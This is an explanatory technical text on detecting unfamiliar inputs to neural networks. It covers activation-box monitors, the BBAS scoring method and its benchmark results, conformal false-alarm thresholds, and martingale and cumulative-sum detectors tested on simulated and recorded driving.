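An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the last hidden layer of the car's network has two neurons, A and B, and the training set contains six frames correctly classified as "vehicle ahead".

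| Frames | Activations of A and B | Range of A | Range of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | (2.0, 0.4), (2.4, 0.6), (2.2, 0.8) | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Three lorries | (0.5, 3.0), (0.9, 3.4), (0.7, 2.6) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 3.4 |

Both neurons are on in every training frame, so a pattern monitor with γ = 0 stores the single pattern 11 and accepts a new frame at (8, 9). One box around all six training frames rejects it. But that box has an area of 5.7, most of it empty, and accepts a new frame at (1.5, 1.9), far from both groups. Two boxes, one around each group, have a combined area of 0.48 and reject both new frames.

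The training labels do not distinguish cars from lorries, so the method has to find such groups itself. Within each class, Henzinger and colleagues apply k-means clustering, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. They add clusters until the fit improves by less than a threshold, then fit a box to each one. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the activations fall in none of the boxes for the predicted class. For example, a frame that the network labels "clear road" raises an alarm if its activations fall only in a "vehicle ahead" box.

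The monitor never rejects an input that helped to build its boxes, but a single unusual training input can make a box much larger. If the car cluster also contained a frame at (2.2, 2.0), its box would be four times as large. Henzinger and colleagues leave out training inputs that the network misclassified, and found that this reduced misses.

According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, another group independently developed box monitors at about the same time because they wanted to prove that a network never gives an unsafe output. Checking every possible image is intractable, but it is much easier to check the later layers for every set of activations inside a box. The proof holds only for images whose activations are inside the box, which the monitor checks at runtime.

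### Tests and box enlargement

To test their monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in each dataset and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The datasets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Flagging images with a cut-off on the network's confidence worked poorly when the network had learned only a few classes. When the researchers extended the boxes to include the test images of the known classes, false alarms disappeared and the monitor often caught almost as many unfamiliar images as before, so the original boxes had been slightly too small.

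In use, a designer cannot fit the boxes to inputs that have not arrived yet, but can enlarge them by a fixed percentage. If a box has its centre at c and extends hⱼ to either side along neuron j, it must grow by the factor

s = max over j of |vⱼ − cⱼ| / hⱼ

to reach a new activation v. For example, a frame at (2.42, 0.70) is just outside the car box. That box has its centre at (2.2, 0.6) and extends 0.2 to either side, so s is 1.1 and an enlargement of 10% is enough. The frame at (1.5, 1.9) needs a factor of 4 even for the nearer box. On digits, with five known classes and five unknown, an enlargement of 9% removed all false alarms.

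Enlarging a box by a percentage of each interval's width has no effect on intervals of zero width. If a neuron was off for every training input in a cluster, its range after ReLU is 0 to 0, and any positive activation raises an alarm, whatever the percentage. Adding a fixed margin to every interval avoids this.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius along every neuron, while neurons vary over different ranges. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, fit more tightly. But boxes in four layers, with an alarm if the input fell outside the boxes in any layer, caught more unfamiliar digits than octagons in one layer and raised fewer false alarms. Checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with the four-layer boxes, 121 seconds with the octagons, and 17 seconds with an on/off pattern monitor on one layer.

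### Boxes for wrong decisions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, point out that these tests also credited the monitor for alarms on misclassified inputs from known classes. Their own monitor uses such errors by storing two sets of boxes for each class, one for training inputs that the network correctly assigned to the class and one for those it wrongly assigned to it.

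Suppose the car's network mistook two frames of clear road for vehicles, with activations of (2.3, 0.7) and (2.7, 0.9). The box around them overlaps the car box. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

| New frame | In a box of correct decisions | In a box of wrong decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.10, 0.70) | yes | no | accept |
| (2.35, 0.75) | yes | yes | uncertain |
| (2.60, 0.80) | no | yes | reject |
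| (1.50, 1.90) | no | no | reject |

An input outside the correct boxes is rejected with or without the extra boxes, so the extra boxes can only turn an acceptance into "uncertain". Frequent "uncertain" verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network's right and wrong decisions produce similar activations.

Wu and colleagues also measure how much empty space clustering removes. They divide the single large box into a grid, with as many steps along each neuron as there are training inputs, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. They count cells instead of comparing volumes because a box with zero width along any one neuron has zero volume. In the example with six frames, the two boxes touch 6 of 36 cells, or 17%. This is higher than their true share of the area, 8%, because the count includes cells that they only partly cover.

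In tests with digits as familiar inputs and clothing as unfamiliar ones, false alarms were rare, but misses were very common until the clusters became small. Clusters can become too small, and in the extreme case each box contains a single training input. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit network but usually the fourth from last for a clothing network, and Wu and colleagues found no rule for predicting which layer is best.

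### Channel summaries in Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extends boxes to convolutional layers, which make up most of many image networks. These layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel, with one value per location. If a car moves within the image, its responses move within the grid. Limits on individual grid positions would therefore flag harmless shifts, much as pixel distances did for the fence.

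Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS) reduces each channel to three numbers: the fraction of locations where the response is positive, the lowest response and the highest response. For example, a channel with responses of −1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and −0.3, in any order, gives 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. This reduces a layer with 64 channels on a 16 by 16 grid from 16,384 values to 192. BBAS takes the responses before the ReLU step, which would turn negative minima into zeros. It also monitors the last hidden layer, whose values the network uses to compute its class scores.

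Separate evidence supports including the highest response. Networks often average each channel over its grid before the final layers, which hides whether the response was strong in a few places or weak everywhere. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* that familiar inputs are much more likely than unfamiliar ones to produce a few strong responses within a channel.

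BBAS divides each layer's list of minima by the list's norm (its length as a vector), and does the same for the maxima and for the last hidden layer. Only the relative sizes within each list then matter, which makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in the overall strength of the activations. For example, if fog weakened every activation in the monitored layers by the same factor, none of the monitored values would change.

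### Separate features for clustering

Henzinger and colleagues clustered the same activations that they enclosed in boxes. Clustering becomes unreliable with many variables, so Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster on a shorter list and build the boxes on the full list. For convolutional networks, the shorter list contains only the fractions of positive responses. For fully connected networks, it is the on/off pattern, compared by Hamming distance, as in the 2018 monitor.

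The clustering is hierarchical. It starts with each input as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The complete-linkage rule measures the distance between two groups by their two furthest members, which discourages long, thin clusters that would leave a box mostly empty. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training inputs, rounded down. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each class gets 70 boxes, averaging about 71 images each. A box takes as much space as two stored inputs, so 70 boxes need about 1/36 of the space that a nearest-neighbour method would need to store the same features for all 5,000 images.

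### Counting and measuring exceedances

A new familiar input can easily fall outside at least one of many intervals, so a strict test raises too many false alarms. An earlier method, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe, tolerates a fixed number of neurons outside their usual range. BBAS turns the number into a score. For a class k, the exceedance count of an input x is

EC(x, k) = min over the boxes of k of the number of variables outside their interval

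The alternative, the exceedance distance, adds up how far the variables are outside:

ED(x, k) = min over the boxes of k of Σⱼ max(0, Lⱼ − φⱼ(x), φⱼ(x) − Uⱼ)

Here φⱼ(x) is the value of variable j, and Lⱼ and Uⱼ are the box's limits for it. The next table shows both scores for the two-neuron example, without dividing the activations by their length.

| New frame | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
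|---|---|---|
| (2.10, 0.70) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.42, 0.70) | 1 | 0.02 |
| (6.00, 0.70) | 1 | 3.6 |
| (1.50, 1.90) | 2 | 1.3 |

For the last frame, A is 0.6 above the lorry box and B is 0.7 below it, which gives 1.3. The car box would give 1.6, so the lorry box sets the score. The count is the same for the second and third frames, although the third is much further out. The two scores also rank the third and fourth frames differently.

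Both scores depend on the predicted class, which may itself be in doubt. BBAS can therefore average the scores over all classes, weighted by the network's percentages pₖ(x):

S(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) × EC(x, k)

If the network gives "vehicle ahead" 60% and "clear road" 40%, and the counts for these classes are 3 and 12, the weighted average is 6.6. Averaging also raises the score of familiar inputs that lie between two classes if they fit the boxes of only one.

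### What a box means for the inputs

A box around a network's activations corresponds to a region of inputs. A ReLU network is linear on each of the pieces of input space that Hein and colleagues' proof relied on. Within each piece, every limit of the box is a flat boundary, so the accepted inputs form a convex shape with flat sides. The whole accepted region is the union of these shapes.

The inputs that a box accepts can form separate regions that are far apart. Suppose a network has a single input x. Two neurons in its first layer compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and one neuron in its second layer adds them, which gives the absolute value of x. If the training inputs lie between 1 and 2, the second-layer neuron's interval is also 1 to 2, so the monitor accepts x = −1.5 although no training input is negative. Intervals for the first-layer neurons would exclude this input.

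Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that if n monitored neurons have intervals extending to both sides of zero, the accepted region has at most 2ⁿ parts, or 1,024 for ten such neurons. Clustering by on/off pattern keeps n small because inputs in the same cluster turn on mostly the same neurons. Yahiaoui and colleagues also prove that the region is bounded if the box covers every layer and the first layer's weight matrix has full rank, so that the layer keeps all the information in the input.

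These results apply less directly to the image version of BBAS. It monitors only late layers, so the proof of boundedness does not cover it, and dividing by the length of a list makes some of the boundaries curved.

### AUROC and FPR95

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on a public benchmark described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark uses two measures of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

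AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If four familiar inputs score 0, 0, 1 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones score 2 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875, which the benchmark reports as 87.5.

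FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Papers disagree on which inputs count as positive, and this changes what FPR95 measures. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so in this benchmark FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The miss rates in the previous section use the opposite convention, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs missed. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulate a detector whose error rate is 46% under one convention and 80% under the other.

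They also criticise the usual practice of setting the threshold separately for each collection of unfamiliar images. A deployed monitor has one threshold, and its designer cannot tune it for inputs nobody has seen. FPR95 is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it does not predict the false-alarm rate of a deployed monitor.

### Benchmark results

The next table compares BBAS with the nearest-neighbour score on networks trained for each collection. The distance score uses only the predicted class, while the averaged count uses all classes. The last column gives FPR95 for the averaged count.

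| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | BBAS distance, AUROC | BBAS averaged count, AUROC | BBAS averaged count, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 92.96 | 95.15 | 94.50 | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.64 | 90.70 | 90.74 | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.40 | 87.26 | 88.65 | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.18 | 77.34 | 79.96 | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 93.16 | 91.35 | 94.83 | 22.5% |
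| ImageNet-200 | near | 81.57 | 79.93 | 83.58 | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 90.18 | 91.20 | 95.11 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 71.10 | 74.31 | 78.60 | 66.2% |

The averaged count beats nearest neighbours on far images in all four collections. On near images, the two are nearly equal for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and BBAS is ahead for ImageNet. Averaging over classes matters most for the two ImageNet collections, where the predicted class is more often uncertain because there are 200 and 1,000 classes. On far images, it raises the count's AUROC from 91.52 to 94.83 for ImageNet-200 and from 91.83 to 95.11 for ImageNet-1K.

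On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of the averaged count drops from 95.11 on far images to 78.60 on near ones. To catch 95% of the near images, the monitor would have to reject about two thirds of familiar images. Part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, sorted ImageNet's unfamiliar collections into near and far by how hard they were for existing detectors to flag. Near images were therefore bound to give worse results for typical methods. For CIFAR, they sorted the collections by what the images show.

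Methods that do not measure distances sometimes did better. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations at runtime, reached 96.53 on far images and 81.36 on near ones for ImageNet-1K. Better features may help more than a better shape. Barkley and colleagues' single ellipsoid, using features from a large pretrained encoder, averaged 88.7 on the two near collections for ImageNet-200. The best version of BBAS, using features from a much smaller network, reached 84.09.

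BBAS also works with transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. On two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, the averaged count scored 82.33 and 83.02 on near images, compared with 80.09 and 78.97 for the best competing methods. On far images, it scored slightly below the best competing method.

### The choice of layers and clusters

Yahiaoui and colleagues varied one part of BBAS at a time on the CIFAR networks, using the exceedance count for the predicted class. The table shows the AUROC as they added convolutional layers to the last hidden layer, working backward from the end of the network.

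| Convolutional layers added | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
| 1 | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| 2 | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| 3 | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| 4 | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures. These differ between CIFAR photographs and far images such as house numbers, so adding earlier layers helps flag the far images. Near images have textures similar to those of familiar images, so the extra intervals add little information and can add noise. The researchers chose two layers for CIFAR as a compromise, and one for ImageNet.

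Choosing among the three channel summaries involves a similar trade-off. Using only the fraction of positive responses gave the best result on far images for CIFAR-10 (95.83) but the worst on near images for CIFAR-100 (72.06). Using all three summaries together with the last hidden layer gave 94.47 and 77.45 on the same two tests.

BBAS gives every interval equal weight, although some neurons affect the network's decision much more than others. As future work, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest weighting the intervals by importance. A related method in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) already combines each neuron's output with its influence on the decision. It outperformed 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

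The features used for clustering made little difference, with AUROC varying by at most 1.4 points in any test. The clustering algorithm mattered more. Complete linkage gave the best results on far images, and k-means did worse. More clusters improved the results for CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened them on near images for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each small cluster gives a poor estimate of the range of familiar values.

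Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the network and 14 spent clustering. Finding the minima and maxima took less than a tenth of a second. At test time, scoring the whole dataset added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network took.

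## Setting the boundary between false alarms and misses

Better features or a better-shaped region can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time. Once the designer has chosen both, only the threshold can still be adjusted, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The designer can set the false-alarm rate using familiar inputs alone, but the miss rate also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the system encounters.

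### Why the miss rate stays unknown

The miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. For the brightness and contrast rectangle, it would be near 0% if all the unfamiliar frames showed thick fog, and near 100% if they all showed overturned trailers in bright sun. The false-alarm rate would be the same in both cases.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in some situations no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, no single method works for every such pair, however many training inputs it receives. A finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and the data do not show whether a new input in one of those gaps is familiar.

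Detection becomes possible with further assumptions. If the designer knows that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from the familiar region, the monitor can accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training input. It then never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as training data accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for the case where the familiar and unfamiliar regions do not overlap and the density of inputs varies smoothly in at least one of them. In both cases, they can say in advance how much data is enough if the size of the familiar region has a known limit.

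Familiar data alone cannot confirm that there is a gap of width τ, and feature collapse would reduce the gap to zero.

### Thresholds taken from the fitting data

A designer who measures the false-alarm rate on the inputs used to fit the region will underestimate it. Suppose a box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each feature over 999 training inputs, so it rejects none of them. On any one feature, a new familiar input is equally likely to take each of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The lowest and highest places are outside the box, so the input has a 0.2% chance of falling outside on that feature.

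With many features, these small chances add up. BBAS records 192 features for a layer with 64 channels. If they were independent, the chance of a new input falling outside at least one interval would be 1 − 0.998¹⁹², or 32%. Real features are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but the false-alarm rate on the training data is 0% either way.

Other methods have the same bias. The parameter ν in a one-class SVM limits only the share of training points that fall outside the region, and a nearest-neighbour search gives each training input a distance of zero because it finds the input's own stored copy. Enlarging boxes by a fixed percentage counteracts the bias, but the percentage does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

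### The split-conformal threshold

Split-conformal calibration removes this bias by setting the threshold on data that was not used to fit the region. The designer divides the familiar inputs into a fitting set and a calibration set, fits the region to the first, freezes everything that affects the score, and then sets the threshold from the calibration set's scores.

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and the false-alarm budget is 1%. The threshold is the 990th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input scores higher. A new familiar input brings the total to 1,000 inputs. If these are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take each of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold when its rank is between 991 and 1,000. That is 10 ranks out of 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm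 is exactly 1%.

For n calibration scores and a budget α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α. Since k cannot exceed n, a 1% budget needs at least 99 calibration scores, in which case the threshold is the largest of them.

The same rule can be written with a *p-value*, the share of scores at least as high as the new one, counting the new score itself:

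p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the extra 1 makes the guarantee hold for a finite calibration set and prevents a p-value of zero. It also warns that this calibration is invalid for a few detectors in a widely used software library, because their scoring function does not stay fixed after training.

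The guarantee does not depend on how good the score is. A monitor that gave each frame a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would miss 99% of unfamiliar inputs.

Christensen and colleagues use the same rule for their kernel region, but reverse the order because a high affinity means an input is inside. They tested it on three artificial regions with 250 to 2,500 calibration records. False-alarm rates were between 0.63% and 1.10% with a budget of 1%, and between 9.85% and 10.35% with a budget of 10%.

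### Averages over conditions and calibration sets

The 1% is an average over all familiar inputs, so the false-alarm rate may differ greatly between conditions. Suppose 90% of the calibration frames show open road and 10% show tunnels. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on open road and 9.1% in tunnels would meet the budget exactly. A designer can calibrate separately for tunnels, but needs at least 99 tunnel frames to do so with a 1% budget.

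If the car then spends half its time in tunnels, the overall false-alarm rate rises to 4.6%. New inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, even though the set contains both tunnel and open-road frames. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that weights each calibration score by the frequency of such inputs in use divided by their frequency in the calibration set. Tunnel frames would count five times as much as before, and open-road frames 0.56 times as much. The correction requires good estimates of these ratios, and it cannot help with conditions absent from the calibration set.

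The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a deployed monitor has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the achieved rate, which follows a beta distribution. For 999 independent scores and a 1% budget, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is

√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)) = √(0.01 × 0.99/1001) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

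About 95% of calibration sets would give a false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 scores, one set in twenty would give a rate above 3%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guideline, which typically gives a rate between 8% and 12% for a 10% budget.

A designer who wants more assurance about a particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold, though this raises the miss rate. With 999 independent scores, taking the 994th smallest lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, and over 90% of calibration sets then give a rate of at most 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives corrections of this kind that hold for every threshold at once, so the designer can change the allowed false-alarm rate later without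 losing the guarantee.

### False alarms per hour

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms is 1,080 an hour, even if nothing unfamiliar appears. Reducing this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1/108,000 and at least 107,999 calibration scores.

Most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and 95 of them raise an alarm. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.94% of all alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095% while the monitor still caught 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

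When someone has to investigate each alarm, the share of alarms that are false may matter more than the share of familiar inputs that raise one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected value of that share, called the *false discovery rate*. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

where α is now the permitted false discovery rate. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on a standard anomaly-detection dataset, with a permitted rate of 20%, 18% of the flagged inputs were false alarms and the procedure caught 99% of the anomalies.

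The procedure needs the entire batch, so it is better suited to reviewing a day's recordings than to warning a driver. It also needs a large calibration set. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the batch has 10,000 frames and the permitted rate is 10%, the condition can hold only for k ≥ 100, so the procedure flags either no frames or at least 100.

### Evidence from successive frames

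Fog lasts for many frames, so a monitor can wait for several unusual frames before it raises an alarm. The alarm in Yang and colleagues' braking test, for example, required five marked frames out of ten. A *martingale* is a more formal method that gives more weight to more unusual frames.

The martingale resembles a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

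εp^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If familiar inputs give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of this factor is 1, so the capital has no tendency to grow. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three frames in a row with p = 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125.

Ville's inequality gives an alarm threshold for the capital. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance that the capital ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the run.

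This bound requires each factor to be fair given everything that came before, and p-values from one fixed calibration set do not strictly meet that condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that these p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every later p-value tends to be low too. Bates and colleagues measure the effect on Fisher's test, which combines many p-values into a single decision about a batch. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5%, because the tiny correlations between pairs of p-values add up over the batch.

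### The cumulative-sum detector in driving tests

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) applies these ideas to camera frames. One of its detectors uses a variational autoencoder to generate several slightly different reconstructions of each frame. The detector turns each reconstruction error into a p-value and combines the p-values into a martingale. It averages the martingale over all values of ε, so the designer does not have to choose one.

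A cumulative sum then adds up the evidence from successive frames:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − δ)

In the experiments, Mₜ is the logarithm of the martingale for frame t, because the martingale becomes very large. The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold. The constant δ is the amount of evidence a frame can contribute without raising Sₜ. For example, suppose δ is 6, the alarm threshold is 30, and a familiar frame typically gives M = 4. Sₜ then stays at zero during familiar frames. One odd frame with M = 20 raises it to 14, after which it falls by 2 with each familiar frame. Three such odd frames in a row raise it from zero to 42 and set off the alarm.

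The other detector uses Deep SVDD. It computes one p-value per frame from the distance to the centre, combines the p-values from the last 10 to 20 frames into a martingale, and compares the martingale directly with a threshold.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated emergency braking system. Rain in the training data was at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 108 test runs the rain stayed within that range, and in 92 it gradually rose above it. They also used recordings from Ford vehicles, treating cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges as familiar and sunny residential streets as unfamiliar. The table gives the range of results across the settings they reported.

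| Test | Detector | False alarms | Misses | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rain | Autoencoder | 0 to 2 of 108 runs | 0 or 1 of 92 | 0.9 to 1.0 seconds |
| Simulated rain | Deep SVDD | 0 to 2 of 108 runs | 0 or 1 of 92 | 0.6 to 0.9 seconds |
| Ford recordings | Autoencoder | 0 of 50 runs | 0 or 1 of 50 | 1.5 to 1.9 seconds |
| Ford recordings | Deep SVDD | 0 of 50 runs | 0 or 1 of 50 | 1.4 to 1.9 seconds |

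The simulated car started at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, fast enough that it would travel about 24 metres in 0.9 seconds. In one rainy run, the error in the estimated distance to the car ahead grew to almost 9 metres, and the car crashed. The alarm came before the rain was heaviest, because the delay is measured from when the rain passed 20.

Without the cumulative sum, the autoencoder's martingale values for familiar and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, which would have caused many false alarms. The number of reconstructions is limited by the 50 milliseconds between frames. Ten reconstructions took about 31 milliseconds per frame, and twenty took 65. Deep SVDD needed less than 3 milliseconds per frame.

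There were no false alarms in the Ford recordings, but the 50 familiar runs lasted only 20 seconds each, or about 17 minutes of driving in total. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, seeing none in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 11 an hour at 95% confidence.

### Dependence between neighbouring frames

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they are not exchangeable, and a martingale can count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose a familiar scene gives a p-value of 0.05, and the next nine frames are almost the same. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the capital by 2.24, so it reaches 3,125 after ten frames. If the frames were exchangeable, Ville's inequality would limit the chance of this to 0.03%, but here it is about 5%, because one in twenty familiar scenes should give a p-value this low.

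Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that on such a sequence the martingale would keep rising even for familiar inputs. The Deep SVDD detector therefore uses only a short window of recent frames. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window's length by measuring how similar the frames' scores remain over time. In the braking test, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, and they used a window of ten in their examples. The window stops old evidence from building up, but the frames inside it are still correlated, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured by testing rather than derived from Ville's inequality. Using only every tenth frame would reduce the correlation but slow detection.

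Dependence between frames also affects calibration. If the designer shuffles all the frames before splitting them, almost every calibration frame has a near-copy in the fitting set. The calibration frames will then score lower than frames from a new journey, so the threshold will be too low and cause more false alarms than the budget allows. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled their frames this way.

A safer procedure is to hold out entire journeys. Suppose the designer holds out 99 journeys, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these maxima. If the journeys are exchangeable, a new journey has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding the threshold, however the frames within it are correlated. This threshold will usually be much higher than one based on single frames, so it misses more unfamiliar inputs.

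Over months of monitoring, a martingale may also raise an alarm because of a slow, harmless change, such as a new season. *WATCH* (2025) proposes weighted martingales that adapt to mild changes and are meant to raise an alarm quickly for extreme or harmful ones.

### Tuning with known outside examples

Designers who have some unfamiliar inputs can use them to choose the threshold and other settings. Cai and Koutsoukos did this in the rain test, searching for settings that gave fewer than two false alarms and an average delay of less than 25 frames. The small error counts therefore show how well the detectors can work when tuned for rain, and would probably be higher for a condition not used in the search. Cai and Koutsoukos say that the settings could also be chosen from familiar data alone.

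Tuning on one condition can make a monitor worse on another. Suppose every foggy frame the designer has collected scores at least 3.5 on the brightness and contrast rectangle. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.4 would reduce false alarms without missing any of those frames. But if light snow scores 3.2, the monitor would now miss it, and the test results would not show this.

Several earlier methods for detecting unfamiliar images trained an additional network on artificial examples, made by altering the training images. In experiments with generative models, which estimate how likely an image is, Choi, Yoon and colleagues found that these methods fail on certain other collections of unfamiliar images (*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2021). A broader set of examples helps, but *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*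 (2018) argues that a model with an extra "none of these" class would have to be much more complex to capture the diversity of everything outside the training data.

Known outside points are safest when they further restrict a region that already works without them. In Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance test, the kernel region excluded most of the gap in the data before they added any outside points. A designer can also tune on some conditions and test on others, for instance by choosing the settings with fog and rain and then measuring the miss rate on snow. The estimate applies only to snow, but the tuning has not made it too optimistic.

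### A data description with zero statistical error

If the designer has labelled examples of unsafe inputs, it is possible to shrink the region until it contains none of them. Carlevaro and Mongelli, in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, start from a version of SVDD that encloses one class and keeps another out. It minimises

R² + C₁ Σᵢ ξᵢ + C₂ Σₗ ξₗ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ, ‖xₗ − a‖² ≥ R² − ξₗ and ξᵢ, ξₗ ≥ 0

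Here the xᵢ are examples that should be inside the region, such as safe states, and the xₗ are those that should be outside. C₁ sets the penalty for leaving out a safe state, and C₂ sets the penalty for including an unsafe one. The penalties discourage errors but don't rule them out, so some unsafe states may still end up inside.

Carlevaro and Mongelli give two procedures for removing unsafe points from the region. The simpler one keeps the centre fixed and shrinks the radius until the share of unsafe test points inside falls below a chosen limit. The other repeatedly fits a new region to the points the previous region accepted, so the shape can adapt.

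Shrinking the radius can exclude many safe states. Suppose the safe states fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, and a single unsafe state lies 0.7 from the centre. To exclude it, the radius must fall to just below 0.7, which leaves 49% of the area. Carlevaro and Mongelli acknowledge that demanding zero error can limit the region considerably, for example by restricting vehicles to drastically reduced speeds to avoid collisions.

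Their first application is an oscillating system with two variables, in which the region should contain the starting states from which the system is stable. The region contained no unstable points, and the reported false-negative rate, which should be the share of stable points left outside, was 5.4%. However, the article's formula for this rate divides by the number of unstable points instead of stable ones. If the rate was calculated that way, the reported accuracy of 98.5% implies that the region excluded only about 2% of stable points. Either loss is small, but the two classes were so well separated that ordinary SVDD with labelled examples was sufficient, so the result does not show how many stable points the shrinking procedures would exclude.

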